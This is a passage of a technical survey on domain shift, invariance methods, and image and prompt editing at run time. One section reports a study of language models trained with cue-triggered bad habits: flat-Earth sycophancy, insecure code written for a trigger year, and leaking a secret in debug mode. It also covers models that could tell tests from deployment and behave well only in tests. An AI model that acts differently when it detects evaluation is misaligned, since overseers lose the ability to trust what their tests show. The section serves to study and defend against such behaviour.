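| The input influences the label, and so does a hidden factor | A review's text influences whether readers call it helpful | The overall distribution of z |
| The input contains both causes and effects of the label | Medical tests predict a disease | The probability of each label given z |

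In Wang and Veitch's retina example, the performance of a screening system used in Thai clinics varied with the lighting, the condition of the camera and whether staff had used drops to widen the pupil. The representation should look the same for all patients with the disease, and the same for all patients without it. Its overall distribution may then differ between clinics when the disease is more common in one of them, which avoids the forced errors above.

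Basic domain-adversarial training matches the overall distribution, so it suits the second row. Even in that case, Wang and Veitch find no general guarantee that a predictor will work in a new domain, because the hidden factor can change how the label depends on the input. They also warn that enforcing the wrong kind of invariance can make a model rely more on the unwanted factor.

In 2020, Tachet des Combes and colleagues found in experiments that matching within each label consistently beat matching overall. Wang and Veitch attribute this to the benchmarks being mostly of the first kind. Matching within labels requires labelled data from every domain, or guesses at the missing labels. A simpler option is to train on altered copies of each input, such as brighter and darker photographs. This is safe under all three causal structures, as long as the alterations don't change anything relevant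 to the label.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

*Domain generalization* is a harder version of the problem, in which the developer has labelled data from several domains but no data at all from the one where the model will be used. A standard test is to train on all but one of the available domains and measure accuracy on the one left out.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced a benchmark suite called DomainBed and compared nine methods under identical conditions. Ordinary training on the pooled data averaged 67.0% accuracy, at least as high as the best of the other methods. The average for ordinary training fell to 63.8% under a different rule for choosing each method's settings. A method can therefore seem better because its developers chose their settings differently. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of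 the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

Improvements to ordinary training have also made it harder for invariance methods to beat. *ERM++* (2023) reports that longer training, better starting weights and similar changes improved ordinary training's performance by more than 5% on five datasets, enough to overtake the best specialised methods of the time.

Results from 2026 look much the same. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, report results for CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the invariance condition that Ahuja and colleagues combined with a bottleneck. These are the accuracies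 on unseen domains:

| Test | Ordinary training | Invariance method |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four image benchmarks | 59.8% | 58.1% (CORAL) |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 62.2% | 62.2% (IRM) |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 74.3% | 74.5% (IRM) |
| OfficeHome (household and office objects) | 56.5% | 56.1% (IRM) |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 46.7% | 46.7% (IRM) |
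| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 42.3% | 34.6% (IRM) |

The wildlife scores varied widely between training runs, but the table gives no evidence that either method is a good default. Changing the network helped more. When Nguyen and colleagues switched from a ResNet-50 to a small vision transformer, the average for ordinary training rose from 59.8% to 61.9%. Newer methods sometimes do better. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* describes one that beat the alternatives by two to four points on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome.

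Results on hospital data are similar. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that no method consistently beat ordinary training on chest X-rays and that many did significantly worse. In a separate test on intensive-care records, the region treated as new resembled the training data, and a strong invariance penalty significantly reduced performance. A developer should therefore check that performance drops in the new domain before trying to fix it.

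These comparisons don't settle whether domain-adversarial training helps a developer who has unlabelled inputs from the target domain. That developer at least knows which differences to remove. In domain generalization, the encoder can only remove differences among the training domains, and a new domain may differ in other ways.

### Why more domains can make things worse

With more domains, an invariance method has more chances to expose a shortcut, but fewer features behave the same in all of them. Nguyen and colleagues study a representation that must have the same distribution within each label in every domain. Each added domain adds conditions without removing any, so the maximum of I(Z; Y), the information such a representation carries about the label, can only fall or stay the same.

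This result alone doesn't show that accuracy in a new domain will suffer. Removing a shortcut, which the developer wants, also lowers I(Z; Y) in training. The loss is harmful when training also removes features that would have worked in the new domain, such as one that is reliable in three of five training domains and in the target.

To see what happens in practice, Nguyen and colleagues used handwritten digits with varying rotations and colours. They kept the total amount of training data fixed and divided it among more and more domains. Accuracy on an unseen domain first rose and then fell:

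| Method | Highest accuracy | Accuracy with the most domains |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL, weak matching (weight 1) | 72.0% | 69.4% |
| CORAL, strong matching (weight 100) | 70.1% | 66.5% |
| CORAL, very strong matching (weight 500) | 67.7% | 59.8% |
| Matching within groups of domains | 75.3% | 73.5% |

Each domain had fewer examples as the number of domains grew, which may explain part of the decline. But accuracy fell by 7.9 points with very strong matching and 2.6 with weak matching, so the matching must have caused much of the decline.

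Their remedy, in the last row, divides the work among six small networks called experts. A router sets how much each expert contributes to the answer for each image. The method matches a class across two domains only to the extent that the same expert handles that class in both. A feature shared by sketches and cartoons can therefore survive even if it is useless for photographs.

On PACS, the experts scored 89.1% with no matching, 87.1% with matching across all domains and 90.9% with the full method, which combines selective matching with two penalties that make the router decisive and spread the work evenly. Without the penalties, selective matching scored 89.0%, about the same as no matching. Training took about 12 times as long as ordinary training of a ResNet-50. A faster version took about four times as long but lost roughly two points of average accuracy across the four benchmarks.

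### Keeping some of what varies

Even a perfectly stable representation may be too weak. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It*, divide the information available to a model into a stable part X_s, which predicts the label in the same way everywhere, and an unstable part X_u, which doesn't. If the unstable part always adds something, then in every environment e

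H_e(Y | X_s, X_u) < H(Y | X_s)

The best predictor that uses both X_s and X_u could therefore outperform any predictor restricted to X_s. But the best way to use X_u may differ between environments, so the inequality doesn't show that a single fixed model can do better in all of them.

Diaz and colleagues tested this on three-dimensional medical scans, where the task is to outline organs, blood vessels or tumours. A frozen network, trained only on synthetic scans, turned each scan into a description that changes little with the scanner or type of imaging. The segmentation model received both this description and the raw scan. During training, the researchers randomly masked some of these inputs so the model couldn't depend on the raw scan alone.

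These are validation scores for three ways of training the model. They measure the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 100 is perfect.

| Shift | Stable description only | Both, no masking | Both, half masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 64.4 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| Brain tumours, new type of MRI | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| Brain arteries, CT to MRI | 51.7 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
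| Heart, mild to severe disease | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| Abdominal MRI, different phase | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
| Prostate, new hospital | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

Adding the raw scan without masking lowered the score on three of the six datasets. With masking, the combination beat the stable description alone on all but the brain arteries, where it was slightly worse. On the final test data, the method beat ordinary training on all six datasets, by 1.7 to 23.2 points. Another method, which relies on heavily altered training images, did better on the abdominal MRI scans.

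The benefit was greatest when labelled data were scarce. With only five training patients, the score for abdominal organs was 53.4, compared with 5.4 for ordinary training and 37.8 for the next best method. The extra network added 26% to training time in one test and 8% to running time, which is little enough to make the method worth trying wherever a suitable frozen network exists.

Jiang and colleagues keep domain information for a different purpose, to weight a set of classifiers. They train a separate classifier for each source domain, using features from which a gradient reversal layer has removed domain cues. A second encoder records each domain's style. In deployment, the system compares the style of a batch of unlabelled target inputs with that of each source domain and gives more weight to the classifiers from the closest ones. The classifiers never receive the style directly, so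 they can't use it as a shortcut for an individual image.

On the satellite images, this method scored 50.2%, against 46.7% for ordinary training. Giving every classifier equal weight scored 49.7%, so weighting them by style added little. It helped far more on the wildlife cameras, where equal weights scored 44.4% and style-based weights 61.7%. But on a measure that counts rare species as much as common ones, the method scored 11.6%, hardly better than ordinary training at 11.2% and worse than a competing method at 14.7%. The competing method might be better for a survey of endangered animals.

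### Removing the cues that reveal a test

Developers judge a language model partly by how it behaves in tests. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, it might behave well only in tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes treating evaluation and deployment as two domains and using gradient reversal to remove the difference from the model's internal state.

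The experiments used two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each model learned three bad habits, each of which depended on a cue in the prompt:

- agreeing that the Earth is flat when the prompt described a flat-earther, but not when it described a scientist
- writing insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year
- revealing a memorised secret when the prompt said that debug mode was on

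These cues stand in for the difference between evaluation and deployment. A *probe*, here a network with two layers, tried to identify the cue from the output of the model's last block at the last word of the prompt. Training rewarded the model for doing its task and for making the probe fail. Santos-Grueiro gradually raised α, the strength of the reversal, with these results:

| Habit | Model | What the probe could detect | What the model did |
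|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Earth | Qwen | Nothing above chance from about α = 0.5 | Stopped only at about α = 1 |
| Flat Earth | Llama | The cue, until α was high | Stopped at about α = 0.375, then started again |
| Insecure code | Qwen | The cue, almost perfectly throughout | Never stopped |
| Insecure code | Llama | Unclear | Stopped between about 0.56 and 0.75, then started again |
| Leaked secret | Qwen | Nothing above chance from about α = 0.83 | Stopped at about α = 0.83 |
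| Leaked secret | Llama | The cue, with no clean drop | Stopped between about 0.44 and 0.63, started again, then stopped again |

The fourth row is unclear because the probe stayed above chance according to the paper's text but was near chance according to a figure caption. All the habits remained after the same fine-tuning without reversal. The training could therefore suppress the habit at some strength in five of the six cases, but only the leaked secret in Qwen disappeared at the same point as the cue. Raising α did not reliably help, since all three habits came back in Llama at higher values.

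Santos-Grueiro checked for each habit by giving the model a fixed prompt and searching its answer for particular text. A habit that no longer appeared on that prompt might still have appeared with different wording. The check that the models remained useful was similarly narrow.

The Qwen result on the flat Earth shows why a failed probe doesn't prove that the cue is gone. Between α = 0.5 and α = 1, the probe performed at chance, yet the model kept agreeing with the flat-earther while passing the companion test of truthful answers. Its output apparently still depended on the persona in a way the probe couldn't detect.

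A probe can fail to identify a domain cue that the model still stores. The model could store the cue as whether an even or odd number of its internal values are negative. No single value would reveal anything, and a small probe would struggle to learn the rule if it involved dozens of values. The model could also store the cue at a different layer or word from the one the probe reads. Even a probe that is wrong every time has found the cue, since reversing its answers would make them correct. And because the probe and the model train together, the probe may not have caught up with the model's latest changes. Freezing the model and training several new probes of different kinds would be a better check, though it still couldn't rule out a code that all of them miss.

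The standard for real removal is also strict. Santos-Grueiro proves that the expected harm in evaluation and in deployment can differ by at most

B √(2I)

where B is the greatest possible harm and I is the information about the setting that is available to the model, in nats. This holds if a given action is equally harmful in both settings. Suppose the best possible detector could identify the setting 60% of the time, and was equally accurate in both. The cue would then carry only about 0.02 nats, but the model could still misbehave up to 20 percentage points more often in deployment than in tests. A probe's accuracy can't be put into this formula as a guarantee, because a better detector might exist.

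Santos-Grueiro suggests that the method could work against unknown triggers if those triggers act by signalling deployment. The experiments don't test this, because each model was tested on the same cue it was trained against. Real evaluations may differ from real use in many small ways that nobody has labelled, and the probe can only penalise differences that appear in its training data.

Removing a cue can also remove information that the model needs. An assistant may need to know the year, and if it can't tell whether debug mode is on, it can't limit debugging information to the people entitled to it.

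## Masking, repainting and translating images at run time

Developers have to build a bottleneck or a matched representation into a model during training, but someone who has only the finished model can still edit images before the model receives them. Some edits remove objects irrelevant to the task, and others redraw the whole scene to look like the training data.

### Painting out what disturbs a robot

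Clutter can make a robot fail even when nothing blocks its arm. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, describe BYOVLA, a system that edits the camera image of a vision-language-action model in three steps:

1. *Name the irrelevant regions.* GPT-4o receives the first camera image, the instruction and five worked examples, and lists the objects and backgrounds that don't matter for the task. A segmentation model then finds their outlines.
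2. *Measure how sensitive the robot model is to each region.* The system blurs one object at a time, or adds noise to one stretch of background, and compares the model's commands before and after.
3. *Repaint only the sensitive regions.* An inpainting tool removes the object and fills the gap with plausible background. For a wall or a counter, the system tries random neutral colours until the model stops reacting to the region.

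The sensitivity to a region is

Δ = (1/KT) Σₖ Σₜ ‖aₜᵏ − ãₜᵏ‖

where a is the planned movement of the gripper for the original image and ã the planned movement for the altered one. T is the number of steps the model plans at once, and K is the number of repeated samples, which matter when the model's output is partly random. Hancock and colleagues counted only movement through space, so Δ is a distance. They first measured it on 60 scenes from a public dataset, where a quarter of the objects scored above 5 mm. After a few trials in their own toy kitchen they lowered the threshold for objects to 2 mm. If blurring a towel shifts the planned movement by an average of 3 mm, the towel goes.

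BYOVLA was tested with two models on a real robot arm. One of them, Octo, put a carrot on a plate in 67% of attempts when the counter was clear. Adding an orange, a towel, a knife, a cup and a donut lowered its success rate by 40 points, and BYOVLA restored it. Repainting all the irrelevant objects didn't restore it, and neither did choosing regions with GradCAM, a common method for estimating which parts of an image a network relies on. Octo's training images often contained clutter, so an empty counter full of inpainting traces may have been as unfamiliar as the added objects.

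On a task of putting an eggplant in a pot, distractions cut OpenVLA's success rate from 100% to 60%, and BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 points. With 15 trials per condition, 20 points is three more successes. Repainting only the sensitive regions worked as well as repainting every irrelevant region, so the evidence for selecting the sensitive ones comes mainly from the tests with Octo. GPT-4o also failed to identify some of the pot lids on the stove, which probably explains part of the remaining loss.

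The GPT-4o call took less than three seconds, and the remaining steps took about two seconds with Octo. Hancock and colleagues ran the whole process once, at the start of each attempt. Octo can issue 13 commands a second, so repeating even the two-second part before every command would slow it about 26-fold. Repeating the sensitivity test brought no benefit in their still scenes, but it might if people or objects moved.

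### Later systems for cluttered scenes

Newer robot models often cope with random clutter but still confuse the target with similar objects. Song, Kodagoda and colleagues point out in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) that BYOVLA can alter the target by mistake. If GPT-4o wrongly lists the target as irrelevant, the sensitivity test won't catch the error, because the model should react strongly to the object it has to pick up.

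The system takes the target and the destination from the instruction, such as a spoon and a towel. It outlines these and a list of likely distractors, then excludes the target and destination from the area to be repainted. The segmentation model sometimes mistakes a spatula for a spoon, so the system compares the model's confidence in both labels. Suppose its confidence is 0.6 that a spatula is a spoon and 0.9 that it is a spatula. The difference of −0.3 lowers the spatula's score as a candidate spoon to (1 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.42. A real spoon with the same confidence of 0.6 and a positive difference scores above 0.6 and stays in the picture.

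Song and colleagues tested this in simulation with the model π₀ and 18 distractors that resembled a spoon. Each figure comes from 200 attempts:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No editing | 43.0% |
| Full system | 77.5% |
| Average colour instead of inpainting | 56.5% |
| No check for look-alikes | 65.0% |
| No protection of the robot arm's pixels | 73.0% |

The plain fill scored 21 points lower than inpainting, which fits the earlier results on black and grey masks. Preparation took 4.9 seconds, and each step then took 421 milliseconds instead of 317. The system reuses its first cleaned background throughout the attempt, so the image will be wrong if someone moves a distractor.

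Editing also hurt performance in some conditions. When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, a moderate amount of clutter slightly improved the unedited model's performance, and removing the clutter consistently made performance worse. Song and colleagues suggest that the model had trained on scenes full of objects and used them as reference points. When the robot had to pick the spoon with a green handle, editing lowered success from 74% to 69% with one distractor but raised it from 57% to 73% with four. It would be sensible to use editing only when clutter exceeds a level determined in trials.

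BYOVLA's sensitivity test can't distinguish a distracting object from a helpful reference point, because it measures how much an object changes the robot's movements, and both change them.

Other systems make different choices about what to leave in the picture:

- *Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)* (2025) describes a system that keeps the gripper and the task objects and places them in front of a fixed virtual background, without retraining the policy. This gives the policy the same surroundings in every room.
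- *LENS* (2026) describes a vision-language model that picks the relevant objects, after which an image generator produces a picture containing only those. The vision-language model received exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have.
- *CodeGraphVLP* (2026) describes a system that blacks out everything except the objects needed for the current step. Its developers fine-tuned the robot model on images with the same blacking-out, so the black areas were familiar.

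### What a wrong mask costs

Realistic inpainting is the best way to fill a masked area when the mask is right, but it can be the worst if the mask is wrong. *VLA-Trace* (2026) deliberately covered things that the model π₀.₅ needed. The model's average success rate on ten tasks was 75% with unedited images.

| What they covered | Background painted over it | Black | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 0% | 19.6% | 47.2% |
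| Gripper | 8.4% | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| Whole robot | 3.4% | 30.2% | 39.2% |

A black patch still shows where the object is, and a mosaic also shows its rough colours. Convincingly repainting the area as empty table hides both. A mosaic could therefore be safer than a clean removal for a system that often picks the wrong region to edit.

Removing objects that the robot shouldn't touch can also make an instruction impossible to follow. *IA-VLA* (2025) criticizes inpainting because it "essentially pretends that objects do not exist". If someone asks for the second cup from the left, the robot needs to see the other cups to know which one they mean.

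### Cropping animals out of their surroundings

Cropping is a simpler form of redaction that leaves no gap to fill. In *To crop or not to crop*, Gadot, Istrate and colleagues (2024) tested it on images from camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife automatically. Classifiers for these images tend to lose accuracy outside the ecosystems they were trained on. The researchers used a detector that finds animals of any species, cropped the image around each animal, and classified the crops instead of the whole image.

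Cropping improved the macro-average F1 score by around 25% on a very large dataset with many rare species. The improvement also appeared on two public datasets. For one species, the score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the classifier's identifications that are right and R is the share of the animals that it finds. The macro-average gives every species equal weight. With an F1 of 0.95 for a common deer and 0.15 for a rare cat, it would be 0.55, however many deer there are. An improvement on this measure matters most to someone who is looking for rare animals.

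A crop removes the background, but it also makes the animal fill more of the picture. These classifiers are known to have difficulty with small animals, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to removing the background. The crop also discards context that a person might use, such as the habitat or the animal's size next to a tree. If the detector misses an animal, the classifier never receives it. Close-ups may also fall outside the training distribution of a classifier trained on whole images, so anyone who adds cropping to a frozen model should test the combination first.

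### Adding noise and taking it away

Masking and cropping work when the unfamiliar part is in one place. A drawing or a foggy photograph differs from the training data everywhere, so projection is the natural choice. The usual tool is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. Its training adds random noise to images in many small steps and teaches a network to undo each step.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Shift Inversion for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, use a diffusion model that has learned only from familiar images. They first mix the unfamiliar image x with noise:

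x_s = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Here ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in whatever it hid. Because the model was trained only on familiar images, it fills the gaps with familiar content.

Coarse structure outlasts fine detail because noise averages out over a large area. Suppose brightness runs from −1 to 1, and a patch of the image is 0.2 brighter than its surroundings. If the patch has n pixels, the difference in its average brightness is 0.2 √n √(a/(1 − a)) times as large as the noise in that average:

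| a | One pixel | 20 × 20 pixels | 100 × 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 2 |

A value well below 1 means the noise hides the patch. At a = 0.2, the model can still place a large object correctly but must generate its texture anew. At a = 0.01, medium-sized objects are lost too. Adding noise therefore makes the result more like the training data but less faithful to the input, and Yu and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate noise level.

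They also prove a bound on how far the transformed images are from the training distribution:

KL(p ‖ ω) ≤ J + KL(p_T ‖ ρ) + F(α)

p is the training distribution and ω the distribution of the transformed images. J is the diffusion model's training error, the second term measures how far fully noised training images are from pure noise, and F falls to zero as α, the weight on the added noise, approaches 1. But at α = 1 nothing of the input is left, and the output is a random familiar image. The theorem guarantees familiarity and gives no assurance that a picture of a dog will still show a dog.

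### Holding on to the coarse structure

One way to use a lot of noise without losing the content is to keep comparing the emerging picture with the original. In a method called DDA, each denoising step also nudges the picture so that a blurred copy of it stays close to a blurred copy of the input. Yu, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringTTA*, compared it with plain noising and denoising as done by DiffPure, which its designers intended for removing deliberate attacks. They used ImageNet-C, photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, at the highest severity. These are the accuracies of a frozen ResNet-50:

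| Method | Average of 15 corruptions | Random noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 18.4% | 5.2% | 21.4% |
| DiffPure | 12.9% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| DDA | 31.1% | 50.4% | 18.6% |
| SteeringTTA | 31.6% | 52.6% | 18.4% |

Preserving coarse structure works very well against noise, which is fine-grained. But fog is coarse, so DDA preserves it along with the objects. In one photograph covered in frost, the classifier mistook a fire salamander for a garden spider but still ranked the salamander among its top five answers. After DDA strengthened the frost pattern, the classifier answered "spider web", and the salamander dropped out of the top 25.

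SteeringTTA produces four versions of the picture in parallel. At first it favours versions for which the classifier gives a high total probability to the classes it initially rated as plausible, and later it favours versions for which the classifier gives a high probability to a single class. This steering raised accuracy by half a point on average. Even steering with the correct label, which is unavailable in deployment, raised accuracy to only 33.5%. Better steering towards the right class would therefore add little, and it can't do much about corruptions that look like coarse structure.

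### Results of Distribution Shift Inversion

The best noise level differs from image to image, so Distribution Shift Inversion starts with a little noise, adds more if needed, and accepts the first answer whose probability exceeds a threshold. It uses a separate diffusion model for each training domain and averages the classifier's scores over the original image and all its transformed versions.

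Yu, Liu and colleagues added the transformation to ordinary training and to many of the methods from earlier sections, including bottlenecks and invariance penalties. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.68 points on PACS and 0.84 on OfficeHome, for an average of 2.26 across the two. When the models had trained on only one domain, the average gain was 2.28 points. Most of the improvement on PACS came from sketches, which gained 8.5 points, while photographs gained 0.8. The transformation has more ways to turn one class into another on OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, than on PACS, which has seven.

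These averages combine gains and losses. On average, 94.5% of the right answers stayed right, and 28.2% of the wrong ones became right. At those rates, a model with 70% accuracy would gain 8.5 points from corrections and lose 3.8 to new errors. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct, though on the photographs corrections still slightly outnumbered new errors.

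Averaging with the original image was important. On cartoons, only the combinations that included the original were clearly better than no transformation, and the others did about the same. The absolute accuracies are optimistic because the researchers tuned the underlying methods on the test data.

The largest gain came in a test with a deliberate shortcut, where the colours of simple shapes matched their class in training but were random in testing. Ordinary training scored 47.5%, no better than guessing between the two classes, and the transformation raised this to 89.4%. The diffusion model had kept each shape and repainted it in the colour that went with that shape in training, so the classifier could still rely on colour and get the right answer. If the diffusion model had instead kept the colour and redrawn the shape to match, the classifier's mistakes would have remained. Two of the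 ten methods in this test improved by less than two points.

### Turning night into day with an image editor

A diffusion model trained only on familiar images hasn't learned what fog or darkness looks like, so it can't separate them from the content of a scene. General-purpose image editors are trained on vast collections of web images and can follow an instruction to remove snow. *Test-Time Modification* (Jadon, Niemeijer and Asano, 2025) uses such editors to turn unfamiliar scenes into familiar ones. The prompt describes only the training conditions, for example a "bright sunny day with clear dry weather", and asks the editor to leave every object where it is, so the same prompt can be used for night, rain and snow. The method needs only one image, unlike most ways of adapting a model's weights.

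For segmentation, which labels every pixel, they average the predictions for the edited and the original image:

y = ½ f(edited image) + ½ f(original image)

They don't average for classification or for object detection, where averaging would require matching the boxes from both versions. The segmentation scores measure the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over classes and then over five models trained on clear-weather images from Cityscapes.

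| Test | Task | Original images | With editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, bad weather | Segmentation | 50.4 | 61.4 |
| Dark Zurich, night | Segmentation | 28.6 | 46.3 |
| BDD100K, night in other places | Segmentation | 29.7 | 44.3 |
| BDD100K, bad weather in other places | Segmentation | 51.8 | 51.7 |
| BDD100K, night | Object detection (Mask R-CNN) | 10.2 | 31.8 |
| ImageNet-R, drawings and other renditions | Classification (ResNet-50) | 36.1 | 60.8 |

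On ImageNet-R, the best training method in the comparison reached 46.8%. The fourth row shows no benefit, though another editor raised the score to 54.2. The main change in that row was the location, and better weather doesn't make one country's streets look like another's.

For one strong segmentation model, Mask2Former, Jadon and colleagues also report scores with and without averaging:

| Test | Original only | Edited only | Average of both |
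|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 60.5 | 60.6 | 64.3 |
| Dark Zurich | 40.6 | 48.7 | 51.7 |
| BDD100K, night | 40.6 | 46.7 | 49.1 |
| BDD100K, bad weather | 58.0 | 55.7 | 58.7 |

Editing alone helped at night, made no difference in bad weather on ACDC and lowered the score in the last row. Averaging improved all four scores, presumably because the two versions lead to different mistakes. Where averaging is practical, there is little reason to use the edited image alone.

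Given a weak instruction, the editor once removed a car from the road along with the snow. Even with a good instruction, its output is partly random. Across ten runs on Dark Zurich, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.2 to 1.6 points, depending on the segmentation model. That is small compared with the gain, but the editor could occasionally delete a pedestrian without noticeably changing the average score over a dataset.

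One editor took 90.5 seconds per image. A smaller one took 2 seconds on the same hardware and 0.4 seconds on a newer chip. It scored higher than the first on the night images and slightly lower in bad weather. A car at 50 km/h travels more than five metres in 0.4 seconds, so for now the method suits recorded images better than driving.

Anyone who can run such an editor can probably also run a better vision model, which may be the simpler remedy. On Dark Zurich, editing raised the weakest segmentation model's score from 19.8 to 44.8. Mask2Former scored 40.6 without editing, so switching to it would have achieved most of that gain.

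In *Building Resilience to Out-of-Distribution Visual Data via Input Optimization and Model Finetuning*, Holder, Khonji and colleagues (2022) trained an image translator for one frozen model. The translator learns to alter dark, rainy or noisy images in whatever way reduces that model's errors, even if the result doesn't look natural. This worked about as well as fine-tuning the model, and fine-tuning the model first and then training a translator for it worked better than either. Training the translator requires labelled examples of the bad conditions and access to the model's internals. Developers who have both could fine-tune the model instead, so the translator is mainly useful when they fear that fine-tuning would damage what the model already does well.

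### Inputs with no familiar counterpart

Jadon and colleagues argue that editing reduces the uncertainty in the image itself, such as uncertainty about what lies under the snow. Editing may well make the classifier more certain, but by the data-processing inequality, it can't add information about the hidden road. The editor fills in what is usually there, so when the snow hides something unusual, the edited image clearly shows the wrong thing.

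Projection is therefore most dangerous when an input has no familiar counterpart, as with the foreign stop sign that McAllister and colleagues describe. They expect their encoder to filter out whatever hardly varied in training and their decoder to replace it with something from the training data. This is useful for a black ceiling, but it could also remove a kind of obstacle that never appeared in training.

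Suppose a mattress has fallen onto the road and no training image contained one. The projection repaints it as empty road, and the driving model predicts no collision for the next eight seconds. Averaging the model's predictions for the original and edited images may not help either. If the model gives a 60% chance of an obstacle in the original and 5% in the edited version, the average is 32.5%, and a system that stops at 50% drives on where it would have stopped without the editing.

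The remedy McAllister and colleagues propose is to draw many substitutes instead of one:

p(x | x\*) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z | x\*) dz

The encoder turns the unfamiliar image x\* into a range of possible codes z, and the decoder turns each code into a familiar-looking image x. A second model predicts the time to collision for each of these. If μ is the average prediction and σ the standard deviation, the robot asks a person for help when

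μ − βσ < 2 seconds

where a larger β means more caution. In the illustration, suppose seven of ten substitutes show an empty road and a collision in eight seconds, while three show a parked car and a collision in one second. Then μ is 5.9 and σ is 3.2, so the system stops for any β above about 1.2. If all ten show an empty road, σ is zero and no value of β would stop it.

McAllister and colleagues tested this on recorded drives of small robot cars and assumed that a call for help always prevents the crash. In a simulation with traffic cones that were absent from training, the predicted uncertainty rose when a cone came into view. The method averted more crashes there than the same predictors without projection, at least when the car was mostly driving by itself. They also trained on recordings of a real car in one building and tested on another. The table gives the share of crashes averted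 when the car drove itself 50% or 90% of the time:

| Predictor | 50%, original image | 50%, substitutes | 90%, original image | 90%, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 85.3% | 87.5% | 50.7% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble of networks | 89.6% | 91.4% | 65.2% | 64.0% |
| Concrete dropout | 82.0% | 88.9% | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| Bayes by backprop | 83.2% | 89.1% | 56.3% | 56.1% |

The substitute images helped by two to seven points when the car requested help often, but made no difference when it rarely did. An ensemble running on the original images averted more crashes than a single network given the substitutes. Requesting help based only on how unusual an image looked averted just 24% of crashes at 50% autonomy and 8% at 90%, so the predictor's estimate of the danger was much more useful than novelty alone.

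The method also depends on an encoder that learned only from familiar images and may respond unpredictably to an unfamiliar one. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge this and offer no guarantee. A sensor that measures distance directly would still detect the mattress, but this helps only if its readings bypass the projection and can stop the car on their own.

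## Rewriting and filtering what a language model reads

Jadon and colleagues could ask an image editor for clear weather because they knew their vision models had trained on clear-weather pictures. It is hard to name a comparable target for a language model trained on much of the internet. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text is blurry for such models, according to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), and outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to check.

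### What counts as familiar to a language model

Researchers can avoid the problem by training a small model on text they control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typos, so any typo is unfamiliar to that model.

For larger models, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used perplexity as a substitute for access to the data:

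PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Here u₁ to u_N are the text's *tokens* (words or pieces of words). A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For OLMo, a model whose training data are public, perplexity was closely related to how often the text's word sequences occurred in those data.

Haller and colleagues then tested whether models represent true statements differently from false ones. On simple statements in their original wording, a probe trained on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B separated the two almost perfectly. The separation got worse as typos, odd word order or translation raised the statements' perplexity. They trained new probes on each altered version, so the decline can't be due to using probes on wording they weren't trained on. It also appeared when they asked the model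 whether each statement was true. Wording that makes no difference to a person can therefore affect a model, which is the main argument for rewriting a prompt in more ordinary language.

The data that shaped a model's behaviour are much narrower than the data that gave it its knowledge. Developers first *pretrain* a model on vast amounts of text, then *post-train* it using methods that include example conversations and rewards for good answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a model that has only been pretrained. That model names George W. Bush, then continues into a jumble of dates and web text. A post-trained model answers in two sentences and stops. Lambert explains that training on example conversations teaches a model what to write when the preceding text resembles examples it has seen.

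A prompt can therefore be familiar from pretraining and still be unlike anything in post-training. A conversation in which a distressed user treats the model as a romantic partner resembles plenty of fiction, but perhaps few of the examples used to train the model in how to treat people. For someone worried about a model's behavior, resemblance to the post-training data probably matters more, though developers seldom publish those data either.

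### Removing irrelevant text before answering

Irrelevant text in a prompt can change a language model's answer. When researchers mentioned that Saratoga is a Californian city with many parks, three models answered that the mayor of San Jose was born there. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, proposed a form of redaction in which the model edits its own prompt:

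1. The model receives the prompt with an instruction to extract the question and the useful context, leaving out the user's opinions. For maths problems, the instruction is to leave out irrelevant sentences.
2. The model answers using only the extracted text.

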